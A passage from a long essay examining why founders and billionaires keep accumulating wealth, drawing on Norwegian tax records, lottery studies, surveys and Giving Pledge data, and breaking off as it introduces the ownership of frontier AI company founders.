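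Estimates differ on how many founders lose their position. In Harvard Business Review's *Research: What Happens to a Startup When Venture Capitalists Replace the Founder*, Ewens and Marx estimate that about one-fifth of founders in venture-backed companies do. Centuro Global's *Rich vs King* attributes much higher figures to Wasserman's earlier work: half of founders were no longer chief executive within three years, and four out of five eventually lost the post against their will. The studies cover different companies and may count departures differently.

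*Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) reports that startups are more likely to replace their CEOs when well-known investors participate, and that performance improves substantially after the replacement. The successors are often outsiders who have run a startup before. Boards therefore select for managing ability as well as determination, and a founder with limitless aims who runs the company badly may not last. In Wasserman's sample, founders who had started a company before kept more control and their companies were worth more, so experience can ease the trade-off between money and power.

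Extra votes protect a founder's position less than we might expect. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman of 79 dual-class companies and similar single-class ones. In a typical year, about 7% of chief executives in each group left for reasons other than a sale of the company. But 16% of the dual-class companies were eventually bought, compared with 32% of the others. Extra votes may make it easier to turn down a buyer, but companies that expect to stay independent may also be more likely to choose a dual-class structure.

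The 7% includes hired managers, whom a founder with a majority of the votes can dismiss. Adams and Ferreira looked at companies still listed seven years after going public. Founders who had been chief executive at the listing still held the job in 75% of dual-class companies and 67% of the others. Founders who had stepped down could still control the company through their votes.

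## 2010 to 2025: what tax records, surveys and experiments found

A founder who keeps control of a company usually keeps its shares and grows richer whenever the share price rises. Tax records from Norway show that most rich people's fortunes grow in much the same way, whether or not they control a company.

### Saving by holding

*Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2019) covers every household in Norway from 2005 to 2015. Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so its tax records show what each household earned, owned and owed. The paper measures saving in two ways. Net saving is income minus consumption, excluding any rise in the price of what the household already owns. Gross saving is the total change in the household's wealth, including those price rises.

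Among Norwegian households with any wealth, net saving, which excludes gains in asset prices, was about 7% of income at almost every level of wealth. Gross saving, which includes those gains, rose from around zero for households with no wealth to 35% of income for the richest 1%. Rich Norwegians put aside about the same share of their ordinary income as other people, but they also kept shares and houses that rose in price. Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding". It accounted for up to 80% of the rise in Norway's total wealth from about four times yearly income in 1995 to seven times in 2015.

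They illustrate it with two people who each have an income of $100,000 and save 10% of it. One owns nothing and the other has assets worth $1 million, which rise in price by 2% a year. The last row of the table adds a third person with $10 million.

| Assets | Saved from income | Price gain | Total saving | Share of income, including the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | 10% |
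| $1 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 25% |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 | 70% |

All three people consume $90,000 a year. The third saves seven times as large a share of income as the first without consuming any less, so a high saving rate is weak evidence of how much a person wants to be richer.

People spend less of these gains than they would in standard models. In those models, someone whose shares keep rising in price sells a few each year to live better, so net saving falls as wealth rises. Fagereng and colleagues suggest two main explanations. Selling an asset can be costly, especially a house. Shares also sometimes rise in price without paying higher dividends, because investors have become willing to accept a lower return. An owner who lives on the dividends is then no better off, and selling shares to spend the gain would reduce her future income. The researchers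 also mention preferences that change with wealth, which include Carroll's taste for wealth itself.

Fagereng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people spent a smaller part of a dollar in price gains than of a dollar in dividends. This favours habit or inconvenience over a taste for wealth as an explanation, because someone who wanted to be richer would have the same reason to keep both. Taxes also encourage people to hold assets that have risen in value. Msall and Næss (2025), in *Never-Realized Capital Gains*, found that a large part of the wealth of Norway's richest households consists of gains on which they would owe tax if they sold.

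But the line between the two kinds of saving is less clear for people who own whole companies. Suppose a company makes a profit of $10 million. If it pays the profit to its owner and she invests the money in new shares, she has saved $10 million from her income. If the company keeps the profit and becomes $10 million more valuable, the records show a price gain, although she has made the same choice to save. An owner who controls the company may have decided to keep the profit, whereas someone with a few hundred shares had no say.

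This could change the result for the very rich. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) traced saving through companies and banks to the households behind them, and found that saving by the richest 1% of Americans had surged since the 1980s. When the paper roughly adjusted the Norwegian figures to include company saving, the typical saving rate rose among the top few percent. The adjustment probably matters even more for billionaires, who hold most of their wealth in companies. But keeping profits in a company doesn't prove that the owner wants a larger fortune. She may think, as Carnegie did, that a company that stops investing will fail.

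### Do rich Americans save more?

*Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2025) found a similar pattern in a survey that follows the same American families over time. Between 2005 and 2021, price gains and transfers from relatives made up over 80% of saving in the richest tenth of households, compared with 40–60% in the middle. Nearly all of this came from price gains, since only 15% of the richest tenth received a transfer in any given period. The share of resources that households saved by consuming less than their income was roughly flat as wealth rose, then fell at the top.

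Even in the richest tenth, nearly 30% of households became poorer in a given period. Van Langenhove used the whole top tenth because the survey contains too few very rich people to study separately. A household could be in the top tenth with around $2 million or less, so the typical member was closer to an ordinary homeowner than to a billionaire.

Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, disagree that price gains explain nearly everything. Like Carroll, they used the Survey of Consumer Finances. They compared the wealth of people aged 48 to 62 in the 2022 round with their lifetime earnings, counting pensions and Social Security as wealth. The second column of figures leaves out price gains on unsold assets.

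| Rank by lifetime earnings | Wealth divided by lifetime earnings | Without unsold price gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom six tenths | about 0.25 | about 0.20 |
| Ninth tenth | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Top 2% | 1.01 | 0.71 |

Price gains therefore account for only about 30% of what the top 2% had accumulated relative to their earnings. Inheritances did not seem to explain the rest. The ratio measures how much people accumulated, which depends on more than thrift, so the figures don't show that these people set aside 71% of what they earned. Someone who saves 30% of her earnings and reinvests the interest and dividends for thirty years can also reach a high ratio.

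Llanes and colleagues rank people by earnings because a ranking by wealth mixes those who are still getting rich with those who finished long ago. They describe a 2025 revision of the Norwegian study in which saving patterns differed greatly by age. Among people aged 30 to 59, the richest saved a larger share of their ordinary income than others did. Among those aged 60 to 75, the share was flat across wealth levels but dipped at the very top, and among people in their twenties it fell sharply at the very top. Llanes and colleagues think these rich young people are largely heirs, which would suggest that having a fortune doesn't by itself make a person eager to add to it. But people in their twenties have other reasons to spend, and we would need to follow the same heirs into middle age to know whether they change.

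The survey behind these American figures leaves out the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list, so it contains almost no billionaires.

### How Norway's richest 0.1% got there

The best long-term records also come from Norway. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2026) traces rich households from 2019 back to as early as 1993. The richest 0.1% of people aged 50 to 54 had 124 times the average wealth in Norway, or about $54 million. Valuing private companies at estimated market prices instead of tax values raises the figure to about $93 million. A typical billionaire has around $2 billion, more than twenty times as much.

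Hubmer and colleagues estimated how much of this wealth came from inheritance, labour income, returns and the share of income saved. They recalculated the fortunes as if the rich had been like households in the middle in one of these respects at a time. An ordinary saving rate would have reduced the average fortune of 124 units by 115, and ordinary returns would have reduced it by about 90. These reductions add up to more than the whole fortune because the sources are not independent and their effects multiply.

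A simple example shows how they solved this problem. Suppose a rich family inherits $10 million and grows it tenfold to $100 million, while an ordinary family inherits $1 million and doubles it to $2 million. The gap is $98 million. If we first give the rich family the ordinary inheritance, its fortune falls by $90 million, and then giving it the ordinary growth removes another $8 million. In the opposite order, growth accounts for $80 million and inheritance for $18 million. Averaging the two orders attributes $54 million to inheritance and $44 million to growth, which add up to the full $98 million.

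Hubmer and colleagues averaged over all 120 possible orders of five sources, then counted the fifth, wealth at the start of adult life, as inheritance. Between the ages of 45 and 64, higher saving rates explained 36% of the wealth gap between the top 0.1% and the middle. Inheritance explained 31%, higher returns 28% and higher labour income 5%. The 36% includes saving by holding, mostly profits that people left in their own companies, so it does not measure how frugally the rich lived.

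The averages combine two very different groups. Hubmer and colleagues call the quarter of the top 0.1% who started with and inherited the least wealth "New Money", and the quarter who started with and inherited the most "Old Money". The table gives figures for both groups at ages 50 to 54, with wealth converted to dollars at the Norwegian average for 2019.

| | New Money | Old Money |
|---|---|---|
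| Average wealth in their twenties | about $40,000 in debt | $11 million |
| Average wealth at 50–54 | $36 million | $94 million |
| Yearly return on wealth | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Gap explained by saving rates | 50% | 31% |
| Gap explained by returns | 38% | 26% |
| Gap explained by labour income | 13% | 1% |
| Gap explained by inheritance | −1% | 42% |

New Money households also saved about 20 percentage points more of their income than Old Money households. This looks like evidence for selection, meaning that the people who become rich were unusual before they had money. If being rich made people save, we might expect Old Money households to save more, since they had been rich all along.

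However, the comparison's result partly reflects how the groups were chosen. A person can't go from $40,000 in debt to $36 million without saving a great deal or earning high returns, so everyone in the New Money group did at least one of these. The group excludes people who saved just as hard but whose companies failed. To avoid this problem, Hubmer and colleagues also ranked households by their starting wealth and followed them forwards. Those who began in the bottom three-quarters saved 25–30% of their income over the following decades, and those who began in the top 0.1% saved up to 80%.

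Most people who are that rich in their twenties inherited the money, so they were not selected for wanting it. Their high saving rates therefore suggest that wealth itself increases saving. Hubmer and colleagues included price gains, while the revised study left them out, which may explain why it found that very rich people in their twenties saved little. Heirs may spend much of their dividends and still see their fortunes grow because they keep the family company. If so, great wealth leads to more saving without changing what heirs want.

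### Different businesses or different wants?

Hubmer and colleagues then built simulated economies to see which assumptions would reproduce both groups. In the most successful one, each person gets a yearly utility of

ln c + 0.68 ln(a + ā)

where c is consumption, a is wealth and ā is a constant of about $4.5 million. The second term is a version of Carroll's "capitalist spirit". Because ā is so large, an extra dollar of wealth is worth half as much to someone with $4.5 million as to someone with nothing. Consumption loses its appeal much sooner, because its term has no such constant.

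Everyone in this model economy has the same taste for wealth, but people differ in how productive their businesses are and how much they can earn from work. Some begin with no wealth but an excellent business, which grows quickly because it can make good use of far more capital than its owner can raise at first. These owners reach 83.4 times average wealth by their early fifties, almost exactly the real figure for New Money. Saving rates explain 47% of their wealth gap from the middle, compared with 50% in the records.

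Another simulation assumed that people differ in patience, so some are naturally keener to save. It produced the right share of wealth for the top 0.1% but got the sources of that wealth wrong. Inheritance explained 69% of the gap instead of 33%, and the group corresponding to New Money was already rich at the start, because patience alone could not make a poor person very rich within thirty years.

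So selection for good businesses, together with a taste for wealth that everybody shares, is enough to produce self-made fortunes like those in Norway. This weakens the argument that people who become rich must have wanted wealth more. It doesn't refute it, because Hubmer and colleagues did not test an economy in which people differed in both their businesses and their taste for wealth. They also chose nine numbers to make the simulation match fourteen facts, so Robinson's complaint about circularity applies to the taste for wealth here too.

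Using Swedish records, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2018) found that differences in returns were the main cause of the recent rise in the share of wealth held by the richest Swedes. They also found that richer people, on average, save less from their labour income as a share of their existing wealth. A person earning a high return might be talented, lucky or unusually willing to take risks, and we can't tell which from tax records.

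### Money given at random

Lotteries avoid this problem because they give people money regardless of their talent or ambition. If wealth makes people want more, winners should work at least as hard as before or use the money to start a business.

Americans who win the lottery earn less from work afterwards. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, linked tax records to lottery prizes from 1999 to 2016 and compared winners' earnings before and after the win. To allow for changes that would have happened anyway, they also compared winners with people who won later. For every extra $100 of wealth, a household earned about $2.30 less each year. A household that won $1 million after tax would earn about $23,000 less a year. The reduction would be about $13,000 for the quarter of households with the lowest incomes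 before winning and $31,000 for the quarter with the highest.

Winners kept most of the money for later years, as the life-cycle model predicts. Golosov and colleagues estimated that each dollar a household drew from its prize in a given year reduced its earnings by about 50 cents and its taxes by 10 cents, which left 60 cents for extra consumption. The highest-income households used more of the money to cut back on work than to increase consumption.

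Swedish lottery winners reacted less strongly. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied about 200,000 players in three lotteries, comparing people who had the same chances but won different amounts or nothing. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize for more than ten years. Winning $140,000 reduced a person's pay by about $1,500 a year, or 5.5% of average pay. Winners were no more likely to change jobs, and their income from self-employment fell.

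These studies are good evidence against the idea that any sudden gain makes people hungrier for money. They are weaker evidence about great fortunes. Fewer than 9% of the Swedish players Cesarini and colleagues studied won more than $1,400, and about 1,500 prizes were worth more than $140,000. The largest prize on offer was a monthly payment of about $7,000 for fifty years, worth around $2.6 million at the time of winning. A $2 billion fortune is more than 700 times as large.

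The size of the prize matters because people in Carroll's model keep wealth for its own sake only above a threshold, about $2 million in the earlier example. Most lottery winners remain below it, so their behaviour doesn't contradict the model. A fair test would need thousands of people who won $100 million at random.

Lotteries can also be used to test Veblen's claim that people soon get used to being richer and feel no better off. In a study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish winners of large prizes. The winners were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had won less, and the difference was still there more than a decade later. Veblen might reply that a lottery winner keeps the same friends and still compares himself with them, whereas a founder who sells a company moves among richer people.

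### Earning more than one can use

Christopher Hsee and three colleagues tested in a laboratory whether people would keep earning after they had enough. In *Overearning* (2013), volunteers listened to pleasant music through headphones for five minutes. They could earn chocolates by pressing a key that interrupted the music with harsh noise. In the next five minutes they could eat the chocolates, but they had to leave behind any they didn't eat.

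Some volunteers got a chocolate for every 20 bursts of noise. They earned an average of 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3, although people had predicted that they could eat fewer than four. About 60% of the noise therefore earned them chocolates they didn't eat. Other volunteers, who needed 120 bursts to earn each chocolate, put up with about the same amount of noise and earned far fewer chocolates.

Hsee and colleagues concluded that people tend to stop working when they are tired, not when they have enough, and called this "mindless accumulation". Weber's farm worker, by contrast, mowed less when his employer raised his pay rate.

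The usual motives for accumulating can't explain this result. The volunteers couldn't leave the chocolates to their children, gain power by holding them or use them to further a mission, and nobody had selected the volunteers for greed. The experiment therefore suggests another reason why a founder might accumulate too much. If people work about equally hard whatever they earn, those whose work happens to pay enormously will accumulate far more than they can use, even if they want no more than anyone else.

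But volunteers overearned less when prompted to think about what they would do with the chocolates, and they were happier when their earnings were limited. Billionaires have had years to consider what their money is for, often with paid advisers. The volunteers also spent only five boring minutes in a laboratory, whereas a founder may enjoy work more than leisure. The result could help explain why someone goes from $20 million to $50 million without much thought, but it doesn't explain well why someone would refuse a large offer after weeks of negotiation.

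### How much people say they want

Economics textbooks often assume that human wants are unlimited. Paul Bain, Renata Bongiorno and colleagues tested this by asking nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries how much money they would need for their "absolutely ideal life". Respondents chose among imaginary lotteries with equal odds and prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion, so a larger sum required no work or extra risk.

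Most people did not choose the largest prize. According to the University of Bath's account, *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022), a majority of respondents in 86% of the countries thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in some countries most people would have settled for $1 million. Every country had some people with unlimited wants, with the most in Indonesia, but they were always a minority. They tended to be younger, to live in cities and to care more than others about success, power and independence.

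This is the most direct evidence that people differ in how much they want before any of them is rich. It also means that selection would not have to be very strong for most billionaires to be people with unlimited wants. If, say, one person in five has unlimited wants, and such people are five times as likely as others to become billionaires, they would make up 56% of billionaires. But no study has followed people who gave different answers to see who became rich.

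The question also doesn't separate motives, since someone who wants to spend $100 billion on curing malaria would choose the same prize as someone who wants to be the richest person alive. And a person with $20,000 in the bank may not know how much he would want if he had $10 million.

Grant Donnelly and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires for a paper published in 2018. They asked them to rate their happiness from one to ten and to say how much money they would need to reach ten. Michael Norton, one of the researchers, told The Atlantic that people at nearly every level of wealth said they would need two or three times as much as they had.

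Someone with $2 million who wants three times as much wants $6 million, which fits the answers most people gave Bain and colleagues, but someone with $10 million would want $30 million, which does not fit. If someone kept wanting three times as much after each success, seven triplings would take her from $1 million to over $2 billion.

However, Donnelly and colleagues asked different people at different levels of wealth. Those with $10 million may have wanted $30 million since they were students, which might be why they reached $10 million when others stopped at $2 million. The question also assumes that more money would make people happier, and the answers don't show whether anyone would give up a free weekend to get it. When Donnelly and colleagues compared people's actual happiness, only those with more than about $8 million to $10 million were happier than less wealthy millionaires, and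 only modestly. Millionaires who had earned their money were also somewhat happier than those who had inherited it.

These answers are consistent with either history, but their regularity fits logarithmic utility. Under logarithmic utility, a person at any level of wealth would need to multiply her fortune by the same factor to gain the same amount of happiness. The answers look more like those of a person with no ceiling than of one who is nearly satisfied. But most of the millionaires had a few million dollars, and someone with $2 billion has 200 times as much as someone with $10 million.

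### Self-made millionaires and heirs

Marius Leckelt and colleagues compared the personalities of self-made millionaires and heirs in a German study published in 2022. They used survey data on more than 1,100 people with at least €1 million and on a large sample of the general population. The millionaires were more willing to take risks than the general population, and more emotionally stable, open to new experiences, extraverted and conscientious.

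These differences were larger among the self-made than among the heirs. We would expect this if certain personalities help people become rich, and it is hard to explain if money alone produces the personality. The heirs' smaller differences could come from wealth, from parents who had the same traits, or from both. The self-made may also have become bolder through building a successful business rather than through having money.

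The survey supports selection more strongly than the earlier comparisons of founders with employees do, because both groups it compared were rich. But it measured general traits and included no question about how much wealth would be enough. A conscientious person who enjoys risk might earn €3 million and retire at fifty. Most people in the survey had a few million euros, and many dentists and small factory owners accumulate as much.

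For *The Wealth Elite* (2018), the sociologist Rainer Zitelmann interviewed 45 very rich Germans, most of them self-made and worth tens or hundreds of millions of euros. When he asked what money meant to them, they most often rated freedom and independence highly. Expensive possessions mattered to some and hardly at all to others.

The desire for freedom from an employer or a bank can be satisfied, and a few million euros would be enough for most people. The interviewees had passed that point long before, and many were still working. They might have meant the freedom to run a business without asking anyone's permission, which requires control and may require more capital as the business grows. They might also have given the reason that sounded most respectable, as Carroll suspected the Gilded Age magnates of doing. Zitelmann interviewed them only once, after they had become rich, so their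 answers can't show what they wanted at twenty-five.

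## 2010 to 2026: giving and inheritance as tests of motive

Every owner eventually parts with their fortune, and how they do it can reveal more about their motives than an interview. We would expect someone who accumulated wealth for heirs to leave it to the family in a form they can spend. Someone with a mission would spend the money on it at whatever pace does the most good. Someone who wants control would keep the company's shares as long as possible, then pass them to an organization that they or their family direct. Someone who wants status also has a reason to delay giving, but a large gift can bring status too, especially if the donor's name goes on a building.

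### The Giving Pledge after fifteen years

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. It isn't legally binding, and the organizers don't track what signers give. In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate their giving from foundations' tax returns, press reports and donors' announcements. Their employer, the Institute for Policy Studies, campaigns against concentrated wealth and wants taxes that would stop such fortunes from forming.

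By 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed the Giving Pledge. Of the 57 American signers from 2010, 14 had died, 11 no longer had a billion dollars and 32 were still billionaires. Those 32 were 283% richer than in 2010, or 166% after inflation. Only one living couple from the original group, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half of their wealth. Of the 22 American signers who had died, including those who signed after 2010, 8 had kept the promise and 13 had not, which leaves one unaccounted for. Some of their estates were still unsettled.

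The 283% increase overstates how much richer a typical signer became. It leaves out seven signers who dropped below a billion dollars largely because they gave so much away. It also depends heavily on Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, whose fortune rose from $4 billion to $173 billion. Without them, the increase would be roughly 215%. Only 15 of the 32 signers more than tripled their money, though 29 got richer.

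Collins and colleagues measured a signer's progress by dividing lifetime gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining wealth. The Arnolds had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given 62%. A gift to a donor's own foundation counted in full, even if the foundation had not yet passed the money on. Such gifts made up $164 billion of the $206 billion that the original signers had given.

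Lutz (2025) reports in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge* that the Giving Pledge told Fortune the review was misleading because it left out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The complaint is wrong about foundations, but it is stronger for donor-advised funds and private companies. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later, and it doesn't have to name its donors. Some signers give through private companies, which disclose only what they choose to. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed gifts of both kinds.

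### Giving away a fortune that keeps growing

Suppose a fortune of $10 billion grows by 10% a year and the owner gives away a share g of it at the end of every year. Each year then multiplies the fortune by 1.1(1 − g). To halve it in 20 years, the owner needs

(1.1(1 − g))^20 = 0.5

which gives g ≈ 0.122. The owner has to give away about 12% of the fortune every year. The table compares this with smaller shares.

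| Given each year | Fortune after 20 years | Total given | Gifts as a share of gifts plus fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $44.9 billion | $9.8 billion | 18% |
| 5% | $24.1 billion | $17.3 billion | 42% |
| 9.1% | $10 billion | $20 billion | 67% |
| 12.2% | $5 billion | $19.7 billion | 80% |

An owner who gives 2% a year gives away almost the whole original sum and still ends up more than four times as rich. One who gives 9.1% a year, exactly matching the growth, passes the halfway mark after ten years without becoming any poorer. Signers can therefore get richer while keeping the pledge, so the 283% increase alone doesn't show that they were breaking it. The better evidence is that the 32 billionaires had given only 17.8% of their combined wealth.

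Ten percent a year is a realistic growth rate for the signers' wealth. Collins and colleagues report average growth of almost 19% a year, but they apparently divided the total rise of 283% by 15 years, which ignores compounding. The compound rate is about 9.4% a year, after the signers' gifts.

Buffett's giving followed the same arithmetic. In 2006 he set aside shares worth $36 billion, or 83% of his wealth, and each year he gave the Gates Foundation 5% of those that remained. After 19 gifts of 5%, 38% of a block of shares is left. But if the price rises by 10% a year, the remaining shares are worth 2.3 times the block's original value. By 2025 Buffett had given away about $55 billion and still had $162 billion. The growth made it hard to give the money away, but he could have chosen a higher rate, such as 15%.

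### Unwilling, unable or waiting

Giving well takes work, and a founder who sells a huge stake at once may push down the share price. But giving shares to a foundation is fairly simple, and Collins and colleagues count the gift immediately, so Zuckerberg's peers on the list could have met the pledge quickly by transferring half of their stock. Practical difficulty therefore better explains why foundations spend slowly than why owners keep their shares.

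Postponement is harder to rule out. The pledge allows signers to give in their wills, so the 31 living billionaires who have not yet given half have not broken it. Waiting can be sensible, since $1 billion growing at 10% annually becomes $6.7 billion in 20 years. But a donor who accepts this reasoning every time keeps postponing, like Keynes's tailor. The reasoning also assumes that problems don't get more expensive to solve in the meantime.

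The signers who have died are a better test because they can no longer put off giving. On average they had given 43% of their wealth, including bequests, and their reasons for falling short varied. The banker David Rockefeller was worth $3.3 billion when he died in 2017, but most of that was in trusts for his children, and only about $700 million was left for charity. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his money in aviation training, put about half of his assets in trust for his heirs. His will specified that nothing would go to charity if there was no estate tax when he died. Both men evidently cared about their heirs, and Ueltschi seems to have favored charity mainly as an alternative to paying estate tax. By contrast, the hotel heir Barron Hilton gave 77% of his wealth, most of it at his death and to the foundation his father had started.

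Some owners may give little because they see the company itself as their contribution, a view Collins and colleagues attribute to many people in technology. This view is consistent with caring about a mission, but it also suits owners who would rather keep their shares. A survey of 111 billionaire clients by the Swiss bank UBS (2026) leaves motive similarly unclear. Nearly three-quarters planned to put more money into "moonshots", risky ventures that might transform society. Their most common reasons included solving major problems and creating long-term value, and a successful venture would also make them richer.

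A donor's choice of legal form can be more informative. Since 2015 Zuckerberg and Chan have given mainly through a private company. They can't claim a tax deduction when they move shares of his company, Meta, into it, as they could with a foundation, but they keep control of the shares and their votes. This choice suggests that control mattered to them but doesn't prove it, because a private company can also invest for profit, pay for political campaigns and disclose less.

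The original signers also kept some control over most of what they gave, since 80% of the money went to private foundations run by them or their relatives. Someone who loved owning money for its own sake would have no reason to make such a gift, nor would someone who wanted to leave their children as much as possible to spend. But such a gift suits people who want power or recognition as well as people with a mission. At least 24 of the 57 original signers gave most of their money to institutions they had founded, many of which bear their names.

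### People who parted with most of it

Chuck Feeney, a co-founder of the retailer Duty Free Shoppers, gave away his entire fortune of $8 billion. His foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, paid out all its money and closed in 2020. Feeney lived in a modest apartment in San Francisco until his death in 2023. He went through the same selection as other founders, so that selection doesn't leave only people who want to keep their wealth. But his aim may still have been limitless, because charities could always have used more money.

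The Arnolds' place as the only living couple to comply depends on how one counts their giving. Lake (2025), in *Have they given enough?*, puts their donations at more than $2 billion, which would be about 41% of gifts plus remaining wealth. The difference from Collins and colleagues' $4.76 billion may be money still in the Arnolds' foundation. John Arnold made his fortune as an energy trader, so his giving is weak evidence about founders.

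MacKenzie Scott received about $38 billion in Amazon shares when she divorced the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, in 2019. She promised to keep giving "until the safe is empty". In 2025 she gave $7.2 billion to more than 120 organizations, so a billionaire can give away billions quickly. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that she has given $26 billion and that her fortune keeps growing because Amazon's shares are rising. Estimates of what she had left in 2025 range from $24 billion to about $40 billion. Even if the higher estimate is right, she gave away around 15% of her fortune that year. Giving away 12% a year would be enough to halve a fortune in 20 years if it grew by 10% a year.

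Whether a billionaire has signed the Giving Pledge is a poor guide to how much they give. By Forbes's estimate, the investor George Soros had given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett.

In May 2025 Gates promised to give 99% of his remaining fortune, then about $107 billion, to the Gates Foundation, which will spend all its money by 2045 and close. The foundation already held $75 billion, bringing the total to $182 billion. It plans to spend $9 billion to $10 billion a year, which would be about right if the money earned nothing. If the money earns 5% a year, spending $10 billion a year would leave about $150 billion in 2045, and the foundation would have to spend $14.6 billion a year to finish on time. Collins and colleagues also point out that the plan doesn't allow for growth. A closing date is still a stronger commitment than a percentage, because people can see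 whether the foundation is on course long before Gates dies.

Buffett ended his gifts to the Gates Foundation after $48 billion and redirected his fortune to charities run by his family, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Races to Give Away $140B Fortune by 2034* (2026) reported that he then planned to give away his remaining $140 billion by 2034, at least $17 billion a year. If his fortune grew 10% a year, he would have needed to give about $26 billion a year. On December 2, IBTimes UK's *'Not Guilt, but Rather Gratitude'* (2026) reported that Buffett had died at 96 and that his three children would distribute shares worth $156.6 billion to four foundations. The children decide where the money goes but can't spend it on themselves, which is not what a parent in Barro's dynastic model would choose.

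### The pledge loses its appeal

The investor Peter Thiel told The New York Times that he had discouraged people from signing the Giving Pledge and "gently encouraged them to unsign". In *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, Angelo (2026) reports that four people or families signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025, compared with 57 Americans in the pledge's first year. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) wrote in The Free Press that some billionaires had been backing out, and he welcomed it. Angelo names nobody who has withdrawn, so the fall in new signatures is better established than the departures.

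This decline could help to distinguish donors who want status from those with a mission. Donors who give for approval should give less once their peers stop admiring it, while those with a mission should carry on. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has claimed that people signed because they feared the public would come with pitchforks. So far, giving hasn't collapsed. Angelo cites a count by the Chronicle of Philanthropy in which the wealthiest Americans gave $22.4 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2024 but well below the $38.9 billion in 2021. MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for about a third of the 2025 total, so these figures are weak evidence of whether other donors are losing interest.

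### What billionaires want for their children

UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2025* (2025) asked 87 billionaire clients about their hopes for their children. Parents could choose several answers.

| Hope for the children | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Succeed independently, without relying solely on inherited wealth | 82% |
| Pursue their own passions | 67% |
| Be comfortable managing the family's wealth | 61% |
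| Use their wealth to make a positive impact | 55% |
| Continue to grow the family's business, brand or assets | 43% |

The 43% who want their children to carry on the business is a smaller share than we might expect if dynasties were the main reason for accumulating. But parents who gave the most popular answer, that they want their children to succeed independently, could still leave them billions, and the 61% who want their children to manage the family's wealth clearly expect to pass some on. The survey also covers only the clients of one bank, which earns money by helping families pass on wealth.

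Elon Musk seems to have been less keen on the idea. Thiel recalls urging him to abandon his pledge, and says Musk answered, "What am I supposed to do—give it to my children?" (Coacci, 2025, *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*). The quote relies on Thiel's memory, and Musk might have been joking.

Whatever parents say, much of their money goes to their families. In the year to April 2025, 91 people became billionaires by inheriting a total of $297.8 billion. UBS expects billionaires' children to receive at least $5.9 trillion by 2040, some of it through a surviving spouse. But a fortune usually goes to the family even if its owner never decides what to do with it.

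The timing of the transfer is a better clue to motive. A parent who cares about what the children can consume would give them money when they are young and need it most, while an owner who wants control would wait. The heirs of 2025 included 15 members of two German pharmaceutical families, the oldest of whom was 94. In a different UBS survey, one-third of respondents were already handing over some of their wealth (Burroughes 2026, *UBS Survey Lifts Lid On How Families Prepare For Inheritance, Change*). Late transfers fit a wish for control, but parents may also wait because they worry, as Carnegie did, that early money will spoil their children, or because waiting can lower their taxes.

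Fore (2026), in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge*, reports that many heirs are pressing their elders to give the family fortune away faster. If parents keep accumulating despite such pressure, it is harder to believe they are doing it for their children.

### How long family fortunes last

UBS counted 1,001 billionaires with inherited, multi-generational fortunes in 2026, up from 860 in 2025. The number of self-made billionaires rose from 2,059 to 2,301, and they still held over two-thirds of billionaire wealth. UBS's 2025 report found that the number of third-generation billionaires had grown by 12.3% in a year and the number from the fourth generation or later by 10%, compared with 4.6% for the second generation.

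These counts don't show how long a typical family stays rich, because families that lose their fortunes drop out of them. The total can also rise when asset prices lift heirs from $900 million to over a billion. Billionaires' combined wealth grew by nearly 25% in 2026, so this probably happened often. To measure persistence, researchers would have to trace every descendant, rich or poor, of the people on an old rich list. Carroll's search of the 1995 Forbes list for the heirs of Pierre du Pont and Robert Morris was a small version of this.

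A fortune that lasts for generations may be weak evidence of what its owners want. Suppose a family has $10 billion, and its wealth grows by 3% a year after spending and other taxes. Every 30 years the owners die, their estates are taxed at 40%, and each owner's three children split the rest. The founder's children inherit $4.9 billion each, the grandchildren $2.4 billion, and the 27 great-grandchildren $1.1 billion. The family stays on the billionaire list for three generations after the founder, although no heir founds a company or makes any special effort to save. If the family had started with $2 billion, close to the median billionaire's fortune, the founder's children would each inherit just under $1 billion, too little to make the list.

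Rising share prices can keep a family rich for much longer. *The number of billionaires has hit an all-time high* (Burleigh, 2026) puts the one-year gains of Rob, Jim and Alice Walton, whose family founded Walmart, at between $13 billion and $14 billion each, which they made just by keeping their shares.

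## 2010 to December 2026: money and control at the frontier AI companies

The founders of the leading AI companies have made choices that help distinguish between these motives. Demis Hassabis sold his company and stayed to run it, and Sam Altman took no shares in his. Others have turned down buyers, demanded voting power or promised to give away most of their stock. The table shows what six of them own and control, using the most recent reliable figures for each.

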